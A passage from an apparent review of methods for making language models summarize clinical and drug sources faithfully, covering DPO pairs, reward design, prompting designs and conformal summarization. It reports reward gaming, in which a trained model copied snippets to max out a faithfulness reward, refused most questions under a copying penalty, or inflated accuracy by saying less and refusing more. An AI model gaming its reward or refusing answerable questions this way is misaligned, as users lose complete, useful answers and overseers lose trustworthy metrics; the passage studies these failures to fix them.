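DPO scored 0.02 above SFT at 1.5 billion parameters, but the two were equal at 3 and 7 billion. The false values came from a language model, not from a second document, so the test doesn't show whether training on values swapped between two drugs would teach a model to keep the drugs apart.

Another way to make preference pairs is to correct a model's own mistakes. Seethakantha and colleagues ran a detector on summaries, each based on one account of a hospital stay. They had the model revise the parts the detector flagged, and used the original summary as the rejected answer. DPO on these pairs reduced Llama-3.1-8B's hallucinations from 29 to 15 with no loss of fluency, but the number of contradicted facts stayed at 8. Conflation can produce contradicted facts, such as a swapped dose, so this training may do little against it, although the counts are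 small.

Liu, Ni and colleagues studied a task closer to merging, in which each summary drew on many notes about a patient. For each prompt, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote eight summaries, and a checker labelled every claim as supported by the record, in conflict with it or not addressed by it. The researchers then paired a summary that did well with one that did badly, but only if the two differed by at most six claims, because otherwise a summary could be preferred just for making fewer claims.

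| Measure, 20 test patients | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in conflict with the record, according to the same checker | 10.7% | 1.9% |
| Claims in conflict with the record, according to GPT-4o | 11.6% | 6.4% |
| Supported claims per summary, according to GPT-4o | 12.0 | 14.6 |
| Average length in characters | 1,855 | 2,159 |

The GPT-4o figures are better evidence because the training pairs depended on the other checker. Two researchers in clinical text generation also compared summaries without knowing which model wrote them. They preferred the trained model's summaries for faithfulness in 56 of 100 judgments and the original model's in 18.

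On 1,000 patients from a newer dataset, the improvement was only about one percentage point with either checker. With GPT-4o as the checker, the rate of conflicting claims fell from 11.2% to 10.2%. The large gain on the first 20 patients is therefore a poor guide to what a hospital could expect.

A checker doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful for making training pairs. About 71% of this checker's confident reports of a conflict were wrong, but comparing whole summaries averaged out much of the noise. Models trained without the limit on claim counts and the other controls on content repeated themselves more and made fewer supported claims. GPT-4o judged 8.6% of their claims to be conflicting, compared with 7.4% for models trained with the controls.

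### Rewards and how models game them

Reinforcement learning doesn't need ready-made pairs. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the answers with high rewards more probable. The obvious reward for faithfulness is the share of claims that the sources support:

R = s / n

where s is the number of supported claims and n the number of all claims. Suppose that one answer about drugs A and B makes ten claims, including the kidney exception, and gets a minor detail wrong. Its reward is 0.9. Another reads only "Take drug A at 500 mg twice a day." A lenient checker accepts both the dose and the frequency, so the reward is 1.0, although the kidney exception is missing.

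One repair is to add a term for conditions:

R = s / n + w × k / m

Here m is the number of conditions in the sources that matter for this question, k is how many of them the answer keeps and attaches to the right drug, and w is a weight. The table uses w = 0.5 and counts only the kidney exception.

| Answer | Supported claims | Conditions kept | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with one minor error | 9 of 10 | 1 of 1 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
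| Drug A at 500 mg, no exception | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Drug A with its exception, nothing on drug B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The dangerous answer now ranks last, as it would with any weight above 0.1. But an answer that ignores drug B ranks first, so the reward also needs a term that rewards answering the whole question.

A model could then get the conditions term by listing every exception in the leaflets. A length penalty discourages this but can lead the model to drop conditions again. With a penalty of 0.01 per word, a 12-word exception lowers the score by 0.12. Including it adds 0.5 if it is the only condition that matters, but only 0.05 if there are ten, so the model would score higher by dropping it. A fixed reward for each condition, larger when leaving it out is more dangerous, would avoid this.

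*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers a partial precedent for a reward that could use a checklist of conditions. Its reward uses a checklist of facts prepared in advance for each question, plus a readability term and a length penalty.

Experiments confirm that models exploit the simple reward. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions from retrieved passages and rewarded it for the share of supported sentences. The table also shows two common remedies: a penalty for drifting from the original model and a penalty for copying.

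| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words per answer | Refusals | Match with expected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward alone | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 0% | 27.6% |
| Reward and drift penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Reward and copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

The model earned an almost perfect reward by copying a few words from the passages. With a penalty for copying, it declined to answer most questions.

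The training method, GRPO, contributes to the problem because it gives every token in an answer the same credit, based on how the answer's reward compares with the average for the same prompt. A swapped dose in an otherwise good answer therefore becomes more probable along with the rest.

Pham and colleagues instead scored each sentence separately, giving credit only if the passages supported it, the model had not copied it, and it added information beyond the question. Across four models and five datasets, this reduced the unsupported share of uncopied sentences by a median of 38% and raised the number of supported ones by 46%. Two language models acting as judges rated the answers about as highly as those from the original models.

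As a side effect, the models refused less often, even when the passages did not contain the answer. The method also discourages copying, which is often the safest way to report a dose. A sentence that drops a condition can still earn full credit if the checker does not detect the omission.

Similar problems arise when the reward is based on factual correctness instead of supplied sources. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), rewarding a model only for accurate claims raised accuracy by 24.7 percentage points, but a judge preferred its answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. The trained model had added true statements of little relevance. Adding a reward for relevance raised the preference rate to 54.4% and kept most of the gain in accuracy. According to *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), rewarding small reasoning models only for correct final answers made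 their written reasoning less faithful, even when the answers were right.

Much of an apparent gain in accuracy can come from the model saying less. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, the best training data raised the share of correct claims in Mistral-7B's biographies from 29.6% to 76.6%. But the average biography shrank from 63 claims to about 11, and refusals rose from 1.2% to 29.3%. Training on texts cut at random to the same length produced about half of the gain, raising the share to 53.4%.

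### Designs that need no retraining

Most organizations that use language models can't retrain them, but they can change the prompt and the steps around it. Changing the prompt alone is unreliable. Requests for accuracy made many models overgeneralize more, and in Zahraei and colleagues' tests, an instruction to be faithful helped most models but harmed others. On social topics, it lowered Gemma 3 12B's faithfulness by 26 percentage points, partly because the instruction also ruled out the separate notes in which the model had disclosed its disagreement.

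**Quoting doses verbatim.** Software can rule out a misread number by comparing a quoted dose with the drug leaflet character by character, but this check doesn't catch a quotation that comes from the wrong leaflet or stops before an exception. It is therefore safest to quote the whole dosing passage, including the drug's name and every exception. Asking a model to quote is also less reliable than having software insert the text. When Zahraei and colleagues asked models for near-verbatim copies of a document's conclusion, the faithfulness gap was small for most open models but 45.4 points for Claude Sonnet.

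A model can first record each drug, dose, condition and degree of certainty in a table, then write its answer from the table. A missing condition then shows up as an empty cell. But any detail that has no column is lost, and adding an extraction step greatly increased major errors in Asgari and colleagues' study. Keeping the original sentence in each row, and showing the model the sources again when it writes, should reduce that risk. There seems to be no published test of this design on merged answers.

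**One source per statement.** If a model must base each sentence on one named document, it can't combine two findings into a claim that neither supports. Disagreements between sources also become easier to see. However, some correct statements need two sources. For example, a sentence based only on leaflet A would miss an instruction in leaflet B to halve the dose of drug A. The rule therefore works better for reporting findings than for giving advice.

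**Abstaining.** A system can leave out a statement it can't verify and tell the reader where to look. If it withholds dosing advice for a drug, it should withhold all of it, because cutting single sentences could remove an exception and leave the rule. To still give an answer, the system can instead choose among several drafts. When Liu, Ni and colleagues used their checker to pick the best of eight summaries, GPT-4o found conflicts in 8.3% of the claims, compared with 11.6% for single summaries.

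### A guarantee against omissions

These designs reduce risk by an unknown amount. Conformal Importance Summarization, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, instead lets the user set a limit on how often a summary omits too much. Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, build summaries from whole sentences of the source:

1. People or a model mark the important sentences in a set of sample documents, for example 100.
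2. A language model gives every sentence in these documents a score for importance.
3. For each document, the software finds the highest cutoff that still keeps a chosen share r of its important sentences.
4. It ranks the 100 cutoffs and picks a low one, such as the tenth lowest.
5. For a new document, it keeps every sentence that scores at or above that cutoff.

If α is the failure rate the user accepts, the method guarantees that

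P(the summary keeps at least a share r of the important sentences) ≥ 1 − α

If the new document comes from the same population as the samples, its cutoff is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls among the ten lowest is 10/101, just under 10%. The guarantee holds even if the importance scores are poor, but poor scores lead to longer summaries.

The guarantee covers only sentences that someone marked as important, and only on average over similar documents. With r = 0.8, a summary can omit a fifth of those sentences, which could include the kidney exception. With r = 1 and α = 0.1, up to one summary in ten may still omit an important sentence. The method also can't detect when two copied sentences are misleading together.

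The summaries are long. With r = 0.8, α = 0.2 and scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method removed 37% of the sentences in transcripts of earnings calls. That would shorten an average transcript from 46 sentences to about 29, although only about 5 were important. In conversations between doctors and patients, where most sentences counted as important, it removed 14%.

A language model can make the extracted text shorter and smoother, but the guarantee doesn't cover the rewrite. In tests on earnings calls, rewritten extracts kept enough of the important content less often than the original extracts did. They still did much better than summaries by a model that was simply told how much to keep, which kept enough only 55% to 70% of the time, when the goal was 80%.

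### Length and readability

Faithful answers usually need more words. The original merged answer about drugs A and B has 23 words and four errors. A faithful version has 54:

> Adults take drug A at 500 mg twice a day, or 250 mg twice a day if their eGFR is below 30. They take drug B at 50 mg once a day, and 100 mg once a day after two weeks if pain persists. One small trial suggests that drug B may ease sleep.

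Readers may skip a long answer or miss the one exception that applies to them. Pham and colleagues cite research on AI search engines in which answers with more precise citations copied more text verbatim from their sources, and readers found them less useful.

But extra length doesn't have to put readers off. Pham and colleagues' sentence-level training made Qwen3.5-9B's answers about 12% longer on average. People compared answers from models trained this way with the originals in 75 pairs. They preferred the trained model's answer in 22 pairs and the original in 12, and had no preference in the other 41.

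The extra words are most useful where an omission could change what a reader does. A system can quote doses and exceptions in full and summarize the background freely. It can also shorten the answer safely by asking the user a question first. If the user reports an eGFR of 90, for example, the faithful answer can drop the kidney exception, which takes up 12 of its 54 words.
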